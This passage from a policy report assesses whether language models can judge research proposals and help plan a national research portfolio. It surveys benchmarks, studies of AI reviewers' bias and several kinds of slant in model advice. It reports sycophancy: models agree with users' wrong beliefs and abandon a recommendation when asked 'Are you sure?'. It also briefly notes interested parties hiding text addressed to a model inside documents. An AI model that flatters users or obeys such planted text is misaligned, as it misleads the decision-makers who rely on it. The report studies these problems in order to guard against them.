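| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no special training | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 59.2% | not tested |

Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and it beat the editors by 17.6 points. Eleven leading models without special training averaged only 31.1%. Gong and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI doesn't produce this kind of judgement, and that models have to learn it from institutional outcomes.

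The right-hand column complicates that conclusion. Leading models assigned tiers poorly partly because they misused the scale. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in the same tier. When choosing between two pitches, untrained models were right 74% to 79% of the time, although half of the pairs were only one tier apart. Training GPT-4.1 raised its accuracy on pairs from 76.0% to 84.3%, a real but much smaller gain. Evidently, the models could often pick the pitch that would go further but could not reliably place pitches in the tiers these researchers used. A planner using an untrained model should therefore ask it to compare candidates rather than grade them.

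The comparison with the editors was also uneven. The models were trained on 4,479 management pitches labelled with tiers from the same scheme, while the editors relied on a rubric and their own experience. The editors might have done better if they had first studied a hundred labelled examples. Each pitch got only about three expert ratings, and the 41.6% figure excludes 31 pitches with tied votes.

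It is also unclear what the models learned. They may have predicted a journal's tier from the topic of the pitch, since low-tier specialist journals publish on recognisable topics. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would have done well too. That doesn't follow, because a model can't link topics to tiers without labelled examples. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. They take this as evidence of robust judgement, but one would expect the same result from a model that recognises topics.

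The trained models' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, which matters a lot for triage. Across the eight fields, their most confident 10% of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average. Standards also change over time, and a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time and put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier.

The ministry could train a model on its own archive of funded and rejected proposals in the same way. The model would cheaply imitate the ministry's past panels, which would help with sorting routine applications but not with noticing that the panels had been wrong. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit a preference for incremental work.

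### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether models can predict which of two AI research ideas performs better on a set of benchmarks. The test used 1,585 pairs of ideas extracted from conference papers. Without training on this task, frontier models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with a tool that found and summarised related papers. GPT-4.1 with the same tool reached 77% accuracy after training on 6,000 older pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five human experts.

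On 45 pairs, those percentages mean 29 correct answers against 22. The best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, scored 60%. The scoring was also strict for untrained models, which were shown every pair in both orders and marked wrong if their answers conflicted. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%, so a score near 50% could reflect some ability.

Since then, researchers have moved from testing models on descriptions of ideas to having them direct experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research problems in AI, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To keep programming skill from affecting the result, the model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one processor and reported back. The tested model then designed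 the next experiment. This continued until it had used 40 hours of computing.

Human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent. There were 24 of them, at least two per problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. The main score is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for the same quality of result. A model that takes 20 hours to get where the expert got in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per run, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

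This is the best evidence that models can judge research well by results, and it supersedes the 2025 finding for this kind of work. But the models got a reliable score within minutes of each experiment and could change course, whereas a ministry that ranks proposals gets no feedback before it commits its money. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

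The models also didn't choose their problems. Jaffe and Sherburn count that choice as part of research taste but gave everyone the same problems. They checked 540 of the models' final submissions for components that don't exist in the literature and found none there or in the human submissions, so the problems may not have called for invention.

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, whereas funders almost never learn how their lowest-ranked options would have turned out.

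Three AI auditors judged the results. A model's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from random picks. Choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15), so the 38% may not reflect an ability to judge which experiments are most valuable.

Models tended to list obvious experiments first and then rank all the experiments roughly in the order they had listed them. Their first choices passed the threshold in 47% of cases and their last choices in 29%, so they seem to have favoured experiments that were likely to work. The auditors were also models, so a preference shared by models would look like accuracy, and no human ranked the same experiments for comparison. A planner can at least guard against the order effect by ranking the candidates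 several times, shuffling them before each ranking, and checking which ones keep their place.

### Forecasts and ten-year bets

Scoring a forecast requires an event that clearly happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In Kanke's experiment, the models' forecasts scored 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate observed on the other papers scored 0.240, so the models removed about a fifth of the error. Averaging the forecasts of six models that had read only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments did slightly better still, at 0.179. Four of the six models overestimated how often their experiments would pass, and two underestimated it.

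Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the numerical scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess (the same score as last time) and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

Most comparisons between models and people involve predicting the results of experiments. Besides the 2025 test on AI ideas, Gong and colleagues cite a model trained on neuroscience papers that predicted findings better than neuroscientists did, and a study in which models came close to human forecasters on social science experiments. In the AI and neuroscience tests, the models competed against researchers, who know their subject but rarely track the accuracy of their predictions. Skilled forecasters, whom organisers select for accuracy over many past questions, are harder to beat. Neither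 Kanke nor Jaffe and Sherburn included human forecasters, so their results show that models can forecast research to some extent, but not that they do it better than skilled people.

A model could beat every human forecaster on questions about the next few months and still be a poor guide to the ministry's plan. "Will any company sell a sodium-ion car in Europe before July?" has a date and an answer, whereas "Is sodium-ion research a good use of public money?" has neither. Guessing that things will stay as they are is often right over a few months, but over ten years small changes add up and the past rate of events becomes less useful for prediction.

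Feedback is also slower for long-term questions. A forecaster can answer hundreds of short-term questions a year and learn from the errors, but a ten-year question asked in 2026 can't be scored until 2036, when nobody will still be using the model that answered it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that models benefit from later knowledge even when told to ignore it, so testing them on old questions is unreliable.

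The ministry's decision also affects the outcome. If it funds a battery type, more people will work on it and progress will probably speed up, which makes the choice look wise, but nobody sees what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Even accurate probabilities aren't enough to rank projects, because the ranking also depends on how much success would be worth. A project correctly given a 5% chance of success may still be the best one on the list if success would be worth a hundred times its cost.

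### AI reviewers and AI-written plans

Reviewers judge options from written descriptions, and how an option is written up affects its score. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight research projects, from gravitational waves to laser fabrication. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, as did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four senior researchers and newer AI models then scored the 32 plans, all in the same format, from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

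| Reviewer | AI-written plans | Human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The human reviewers rated the AI plans no worse than the experts' plans. All the reviewers, human and AI, gave the experts' plans nearly the same score, but they disagreed about the AI plans. The two strongest AI reviewers scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the experts' plans.

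The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where AI plans got nearly full marks, and smallest for how well the methods suited the goal. Both Claude and ChatGPT gave ChatGPT's plans their highest marks, so the reviewers apparently liked AI-style writing in general, not just the writing of their own model family. Asking the reviewer to score the plans before guessing who had written them did not remove the gap. (The two strongest AI reviewers guessed the author correctly for every plan. The human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones; the study's abstract wrongly gives them 100%.)

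Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, but the study shows only that human and AI reviewers disagreed. Nobody carried out the plans to see which were better, so the AI reviewers might have been right to reward clear structure. However, clarity is easy to produce, and all the reviewers found the AI plans weakest on feasibility, timeline and risk, which matter more to a funder.

Although the human reviewers rated the AI and expert plans equally overall, they preferred the expert's plan in five of the eight projects. Liu and colleagues report that the AI plans' advantage was greatest where the expert's plan was weak, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the advantage is the AI plan's score minus the expert plan's score, so a low score for the expert's plan automatically raises it. The finding that humans rate the two equally is tentative, because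 the study covered only eight projects, used one-page plans, and relied on reviewers who were also authors of the study. The AI reviewers' preference is firmer, since the two strongest AI reviewers both preferred the AI plans in all eight projects.

The ministry therefore shouldn't use an AI reviewer to rank a list that mixes human and AI candidates as written. A single model could first rewrite all the candidates in the same format, though this could lose the specific details that make an expert's plan good. Alternatively, the reviewer could rank the human and AI candidates separately, and people could compare the winners.

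### What funders do

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that the La Caixa foundation in Spain already uses language models to triage grant proposals. The models score every proposal, and two human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it. All other proposals get a full review by three experts. This slightly reduces the number of reviews the foundation needs.

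A low score from the model therefore can't eliminate a proposal on its own in this arrangement. Suppose the model and each of the two quick reviewers mistakenly judge a fifth of strong proposals to be weak. If their errors are independent, the foundation loses 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%, of its strong proposals. The loss would be larger if knowing that the model had flagged a proposal made reviewers more likely to judge it weak. The saving is modest because two people still read everything the model would reject.

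Sandström and Thelwall tested how well models reproduce panel scores on a famous set of applications, from 142 medical researchers who applied for fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. Swedish law makes the applications and their scores public. Sandström and Thelwall used six open models of moderate size, which a funder could run on its own machines, and had them score each proposal five times.

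The average correlation between a model's scores and the experts' scores was 0.22, and the highest was 0.33. Two panels scored the same proposal in only 26 cases, and their scores correlated at 0.62. Models did about as well with just the title and summary as with the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns and not evaluations "in any meaningful sense".

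The proposals are over 30 years old, and larger current models might do better. The models also lacked information the experts had, because the researchers removed applicants' personal details and had the models rate competence from the proposal text alone.

These applications are famous because Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that agreed perfectly with these panels would have reproduced that bias. Part of the gap between 0.22 and 1 could therefore come from the models not sharing the panels' bias, and a test of agreement cannot separate that part from the models' errors.

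Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models could help with triage and break ties between proposals with similar scores. For ties, a model would be only slightly better than drawing lots. If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, then for two proposals drawn from the whole pool, it picks the one experts prefer about 57% of the time. Tied proposals are more alike than proposals drawn this way, so the figure for them would be closer to 50%.

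Other funders restrict the use of AI. Liu and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The US National Science Foundation bars them from uploading proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved, and the European Research Council forbids them to delegate their judgement.

### More candidates or better judgement

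The ministry could spend its effort on generating more candidates or on judging them better. A simple calculation shows which pays more. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a bell curve and the scores correlate at r with true value. The expected value of the candidate with the highest score, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

r × E(N),

where E(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. E(100) is about 2.5 and E(600) about 3.1.

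With r = 0.3, the top candidate out of 100 is worth about 0.75 standard deviations more than an average one. Increasing the pool to 600 candidates, the number HybridQuestion started with, raises this to 0.93. Keeping 100 candidates and raising r to 0.5 gives 1.25. To reach 1.25 with r at 0.3, the ministry would need roughly 40,000 candidates.

Because the ministry is funding ten candidates rather than one, the difference between improving judgement and adding candidates is smaller, but better judgement still gains more. If r is 0.3, the ten highest-scoring candidates out of 100 are on average 0.52 standard deviations better than the average candidate. Increasing the pool to 600 raises this to 0.74, while keeping the pool at 100 and increasing r to 0.5 raises it to 0.86.

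These values of r aren't far from what the tests found. If scores correlate at r with true value, the chance of correctly ordering two random candidates is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A judge whose scores correlate with true value at r = 0.3 picks the better of two options 60% of the time, the same rate as Fable 5 on safety proposals. At r = 0.5, the judge is right two-thirds of the time. The comparison overstates the model's accuracy because it treats the researchers' preferences as the truth. If a model's scores correlate at 0.33 with the experts' scores, the experts' scores correlate at 0.5 with true value, and the model detects only what the experts see, the model's r is 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.17. The true value of its top candidate out of 100 would be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

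Averaging the judgements of several judges can raise r, but shared errors limit the gain. Four judges who each have r = 0.3 and make independent errors have a combined r of 0.53. If their errors correlate at 0.39, as Kohli found for models on another task, the combined r is only 0.39. Four people with the same individual r, whose errors correlate at 0.1, would reach 0.48. Adding a few specialists can therefore raise r more than adding several models.

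The calculation assumes that the extra candidates are as varied and as good as the first hundred, but larger batches from one model mostly repeat themselves, which makes a longer list worth even less. It also assumes that the candidates' values follow a bell curve. If a handful are worth far more than the rest, that assumption is wrong, and a longer list is worth more than calculated because it has a better chance of containing one of them.

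Bias toward AI-written proposals can shut out human ones. Suppose half of the hundred candidates are AI-written, both halves are equally good, and an AI reviewer with r = 0.5 gives the AI half a bonus of about two standard deviations of the scores, the size found in the physics study. The winner would nearly always be AI-written, and its quality would average about 1.12 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.25. That loss is small, but almost no human proposal would make the top ten, and if the human half contained the better ideas, the ministry would lose them.

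The ministry could estimate r for its own field by having a model score past proposals whose projects finished after the model's training ended. Fifty finished projects would be too few. If they showed a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.53, so the model could be anything from a nearly useless judge to a good one. The estimate would also leave out every proposal that earlier panels turned down, because only funded projects have results.

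## Systematic slants in model recommendations

Suppose the energy ministry asks a model to score a proposal for cheaper sodium-ion production out of 100. The score varies from run to run, and this random error shrinks as the ministry averages more runs. But the model may also score every proposal about cheap production lower than it deserves. That is a slant. It points the same way in every run, so averaging doesn't remove it. If the slant is b and the random error of one run has variance σ², the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

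b² + σ²/n.

With a slant of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10, one run is typically off by about 14 points and the average of a hundred runs by about 10. If the ministry repeats the hundred runs, the average will hardly change, which makes a wrong figure look precise. To find a slant, the ministry has to compare scores with known outcomes, or change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the score moves.

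### Trendslop

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina looked for slants in models' business advice and published their results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Levina uses the term "trendslop" to describe models' tendency to choose fashionable ideas over reasoned solutions.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Each simulation put a company in front of a choice between two strategies. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven tensions:

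- exploration or exploitation (looking for new opportunities or making more of existing ones)
- centralisation or decentralisation
- short term or long term
- competition or collaboration
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation or commodification (offering something distinctive or competing on price)
- automation or augmentation (replacing human labour or assisting it)

On most of these choices, the models nearly always preferred the same side, favouring differentiation, augmentation and the long term. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* also lists collaboration. The models clearly split only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT leaned towards exploration and others towards exploitation.

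The researchers reworded the questions, asked for pros and cons, promised rewards, and changed the company from a start-up to a conglomerate. The advice mostly stayed the same, and detailed descriptions of the company reduced the slant only modestly. When a model did not have to choose one option, it often recommended both.

The study shows that the advice barely changes with the facts of the case, which is a problem whenever those facts should change the recommendation. If competing on price is right for 30% of companies, a model that always recommends differentiation is wrong 30% of the time, and asking it repeatedly doesn't help. But the study doesn't prove that the favoured options were wrong, since long-term thinking may be good advice for most companies. A human consultant who knew only that the client was a conglomerate might also recommend it every time.

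These were also business cases with two options, while a research plan spreads money over many. Pursuing two opposed strategies is risky for a company, but a ministry that can't tell which battery will succeed may be wise to fund several. Advice to fund both doesn't help, though, when there are a hundred candidates and money for ten. The ministry should be most suspicious of a model's recommendation when comparing cheaper manufacturing of an existing battery with a new chemistry, because the new chemistry is both the more distinctive and the longer-term choice.

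### AI as a recommended topic

Models also recommend AI very often. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, yet it appeared in 75% of the lists. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, in 61% about careers and in 41% about investment. When it appeared, it was usually first, with an average rank of 1.2.

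These figures alone can't show a slant, because nobody knows how often AI should appear on such a list in 2026. The prompts also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", which may have encouraged the models to name AI. So Trabelsi and colleagues ran two tests whose results could be compared with official American records.

In the first test, models estimated the salaries of 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs matched by occupation, state, industry and wage level. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. The researchers then swapped the job titles within matched pairs, changing nothing else. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the real difference in pay between the paired jobs was 2.7%. In the second test, models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university programme had awarded. Their estimates for AI programmes were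 28% too high relative to those for neighbouring computing programmes, so a general bias towards high technology can't fully explain the overestimates.

All 11 models leaned the same way in both tests. The models had no search tools and ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, which is not how a careful planner would use them. The tests also compared the models' answers with records rather than with the advice of human advisers, who may favor AI just as much.

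Even a modest lift could substantially change a national research portfolio, because funders pick from the top of the list. Suppose 20 of the ministry's 100 candidates involve AI and are exactly as good as the rest. Without a slant, about two of the ten winners would be AI projects. If the AI label raises their scores by half a standard deviation (a 10% lift, if the standard deviation of estimated payoffs is 20% of the average), the expected number rises to between three and four. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the expected number is more than five. Good chemistry or manufacturing projects without AI in their titles would lose places, and applicants would soon learn to add the term.

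Several governments that rely on similar models could also crowd into the same field. Nobody has measured this effect on a real portfolio, and some countries may have good reasons to spend more on AI. The slant toward AI as a topic is separate from AI reviewers' preference for AI-written proposals, so a proposal about AI that was also written by AI could benefit from both.

### Getting one's own opinion back

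Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to think, even when the user is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the prompt included a statement such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

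A model's advice can slant toward a user even when the user doesn't state an opinion. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the claim needed correction or qualification. Putting a profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation was with a different fictional user. A director whose assistant remembers past chats may therefore get more agreeable advice than a new user who asks the same question.

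The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people like to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference of this kind. In three sets of such choices, people chose the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. But training can enlarge a small preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition for this, that sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that score highest in training.

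Users can also sway a model's numerical advice. CRA's *Confirmation bias in LLM pricing recommendations* (2026) summarises an experiment with 350,000 recommendations by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two small models that played a pricing strategist. The researchers suggested a price and attributed it to sources ranging from an intern to a reputable consulting firm. Both the suggested price and the standing of its source shifted the advice, although the models gave less weight to implausible prices. Timing mattered most, and after Claude had given its own recommendation, asking "Are you sure?" could make it switch to the suggested price. GPT-5.4 Mini was more cautious about changing its advice.

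A minister's opinion could pass through a ministry in the same way. Suppose the minister says in a speech that solid-state batteries are the future. A director asks for a paper on how they can support the minister's priorities, and an analyst pastes that request into the prompt. The model returns more arguments for solid-state batteries than against them. The analyst has only one page, so she keeps the best arguments in favour and one sentence on risks. The minister then reads that an analysis of thousands of documents supports solid-state batteries, and cannot tell how much of that conclusion came from the speech.

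The best evidence on whether sycophancy leads to worse decisions is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

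Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this result to the chatbot's useful information, which they say outweighed its flattery. A version that they instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chat. The participants read the five arguments against their view themselves, however, while the minister sees a page that two other people have shortened. If those people cut the objections, they remove what made the advice useful in the experiment. A ministry can easily lower that risk by attaching the model's full list of objections to the page.

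### Country and language

Models can favor some countries over others when they suggest names. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 more than 2,000 questions in English in March 2025, on ten topics including universities. American universities appeared in the models' top five roughly 9 to 13 times as often as European ones. The top ten of the 2025 QS world ranking, which the researchers used for comparison, had five European universities, four American ones and one Asian one. The preference persisted whatever kind of user the questions imitated, and five repetitions gave similar rankings, so it wasn't random error. Even DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model, strongly favored American universities. This slant should worry a ministry that asks a model to suggest research partners.

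A country's name can also change the score of an otherwise identical proposal. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate two policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. Only the named supporter changed. Each score in the table is an average of 20 runs.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
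| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini, asked for reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Asking for a short justification shrank Gemini's penalties and created large ones in DeepSeek. Planners often ask for reasons so that they can check a score, but here the request changed the score. A lower score can be reasonable, because a supporter's trustworthiness can matter for a shared computer system. Chupilkin objects that the models factored this in without being asked and without showing how much weight it had. The sample was small and covered only two policies.

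A model's slant can come from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it how to answer, rather than from the language of its training texts. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after this stage. The models read about disputes between two countries and had to say which had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had learned mostly from Chinese text, yet it was close to neutral on China before post-training. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side.

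Six out of seven could be chance, since seven coin tosses give a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. The early models may also have had preferences that the questions did not reveal. A model can also shift in one direction without ending up on that side. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China.

The language of the prompt can also affect which country a model favours. Mistral, a French model, was unfavourable to France in English and mildly favourable in French, but the English result is shaky because the model put little probability on either permitted answer. Five of the seven models became more favourable to China when the prompt was switched from English to Chinese, though this could be due to chance.

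*PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries and found that American and Chinese models had similar slants. Both were, for instance, less likely to help the United States take power from others. A ministry therefore can't assume that a domestic supplier's model will favour its own country, or that a foreign supplier's model will be biased against it.

### Steering a plan on purpose

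Companies and governments already try to influence research plans through white papers, sponsored reports and lobbying. If planners use a model to read documents, these groups can try to influence the model too. An interested party could publish the same claim in many slightly different versions, so that software for removing duplicates counts them as separate findings. It could attach the claim to a respected name, or hide text addressed to the model where human readers would never see it. If the planners use a public model, the party could also keep rewriting its report until the model's summary is favorable, which it could not do with an expert panel.

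The model's supplier could slant recommendations more directly. It chooses the training examples, can add standing instructions to every prompt, and may run the search tool that ranks sources. It can also change any of these after the ministry has tested the product. Answers from commercial models do change over time. Kulp (2025) reports that MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the 2024 American election almost daily, and found that the traits the models associated with the candidates shifted. These shifts aren't evidence of intent, but a ministry that tested a model in January can't assume that its slant is the same in June.

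Chupilkin and the pricing experiment show that a named supporter or a credible source can change a model's advice, and Bladon and Bent's results suggest that a developer's post-training can change which country a model favours. None of these studies found an outsider or a supplier steering a real plan. Intent would also be hard to infer from the advice. A supplier of AI gains when its model recommends investing in AI, but all 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' tests had that slant, including ones that anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Favourable coverage of AI in the training texts could produce the slant without anyone intending it.

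### Testing the remedies

Models can favor the option listed first, and changing the order of the options works well against this slant. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports that in experiments, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 chose the first option 63% of the time, where an unbiased model would have chosen it half the time. Telling the models that order didn't matter hardly helped. Averaging over prompts with shuffled orders, labels and wording brought the figure to almost exactly 50%.

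The models are old, and the direction of the position effect varies. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which covers comparisons of CVs and of colours, reports that models favour the first option when all the options are good and later ones when quality is lower. Shuffling the options deals with both cases because it turns a slant towards a position into random error, which averages out. It doesn't correct a slant towards content, so a model that prefers the long-term option in either order will still prefer it on average.

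The ministry could also use opposing briefs, telling the model in one run that the director favours a proposal and in another that she opposes it. If the two opinions shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions, the scores are v + b + f and v + b − f, where v is the true value, b is the model's own slant and f is the effect of the director's opinion. Half the difference between the scores is f, the strength of the sycophancy. Their average is v + b, so averaging removes the sycophancy but not the model's own slant. Leaving the director's opinion out of the prompt is simpler, if staff can manage it.

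The University of Duisburg-Essen recommends countering trendslop by asking the model for the strongest case for the unfashionable option. This should at least show people neglected arguments, and the sycophancy experiment suggests that people use the counterarguments they read. But a model can write a fluent case for anything, so people should weigh the arguments themselves. If the model also chooses the option, its slant will affect the final decision.

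Better instructions may reduce some errors. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with psychology and economics experiments designed to reveal human biases, and found that telling the models to decide rationally reduced those biases. In the trendslop study, however, rewording the question changed little. A model that rates long-term research as better can follow an instruction to be rational and still recommend it.

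Using models from several suppliers reduces only the slants that differ between them. Suppose each model's average score is the true value plus a slant that all the models share and an independent deviation of its own. Averaging the models' scores shrinks the deviations but not the shared slant. With a shared slant of 10 points and individual deviations of about 5, the average of four models is still off by 10, give or take 2.5, and the models' agreement can look like confirmation of the wrong score.

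Models from different developers probably share slants because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach models how to answer, and some train on other models' output. Disagreement between their models is therefore more informative than agreement. DeepSeek's scores, when given without reasons, would have alerted a planner that the supporter's name was affecting the other three models' scores. If the planner had asked for justifications, that warning would have disappeared.

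A ministry can test whether a model favours certain labels, as Trabelsi and colleagues did with job titles. It could write two versions of each of 50 candidate proposals, differing only in whether the method is called "AI" or "statistical modelling", and compare the model's scores. The same test works for the name of a partner country or sponsor. It takes an afternoon and doesn't require knowing the correct scores, and the ministry can repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model. It can't reveal a slant towards part of a proposal's substance, such as its time horizon, because changing that changes the proposal.

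To check for those slants, the ministry needs a plan made without AI. One team would write its priorities before seeing any model's output, another would use the model, and judges would compare the two plans without knowing which was which. Someone would first have to rewrite both plans in the same style, since experienced reviewers often recognise AI-written proposals. The comparison would show where the plans differ, but people would still have to debate which is right. The unaided team may also favour the same fashionable topics as the model, because the model learned those preferences from people.

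Comparing one pair of plans also provides very little evidence. If a slant raises the share of AI projects from 20% to 36%, as in the half-standard-deviation example, detecting it reliably takes about 120 funded projects from each method. At ten projects per plan, that requires twelve pairs of plans, so ministries would have to pool their results.

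## How much time is saved and what else is gained

Shuffling options, swapping labels and writing a second plan without AI all take some of the staff time that AI is meant to save. How much time AI saves depends on whether we count labour time or cycle time. Reducing the labour in a task shortens the cycle only if everyone else was waiting for the result.

### Two planning cycles at Siemens

The most detailed comparison comes from Siemens Professional Education, which runs the company's vocational training. Since 2019, its Trend Radar process has collected trends and turned them into a short list of priority initiatives. *Artificial intelligence in strategic foresight* (Rohrbeck, Szuppa and Schmidt, 2026) compares the 2023 cycle, when staff worked without AI, with the 2025 cycle, when they used generative AI. The study draws on process documents, logs of staff effort, interviews and two focus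 groups.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time per trend profile | about 3.5 hours | about 1.25 hours |
| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Priority initiatives | 4 | 8 |
| Length of the cycle | one annual planning round | unchanged |

Routine work in the scan and analyse phases fell by about half, even though the team covered more than five times as many reports. Spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately, which offset part of the saving. Drafting a profile for every trend on the long list would have taken about 256 hours in 2023 and 109 hours in 2025, a difference of 147 hours, or less than four weeks of one person's work.

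Nobody tried to shorten the cycle, so it didn't get shorter. Because Siemens runs Trend Radar in step with its annual planning, an early result would have had to wait for the budget round. The study therefore can't show whether a shorter cycle was possible, but it does suggest that the faster work gave the team wider coverage.

The team used no AI in the scope phase, and staff chose every report themselves, based on the publisher's credibility and the report's relevance. The models then extracted and summarised trends, removed duplicates, drafted profiles and suggested links between trends. They also suggested initiatives during the scan, whereas the earlier process had produced initiatives only after the expert interviews. Staff put these suggestions to 57 experts, who challenged them. Those interviews take weeks to arrange and conduct, even if a model writes the material for them quickly.

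Practitioners rated AI's value at 4.2 out of 5 for scanning, 3.8 for assessing, 3.7 for analysing and 3.4 for acting. They gave it only 1.9 for scoping, but they hadn't used AI for that, so the rating reflects their expectations.

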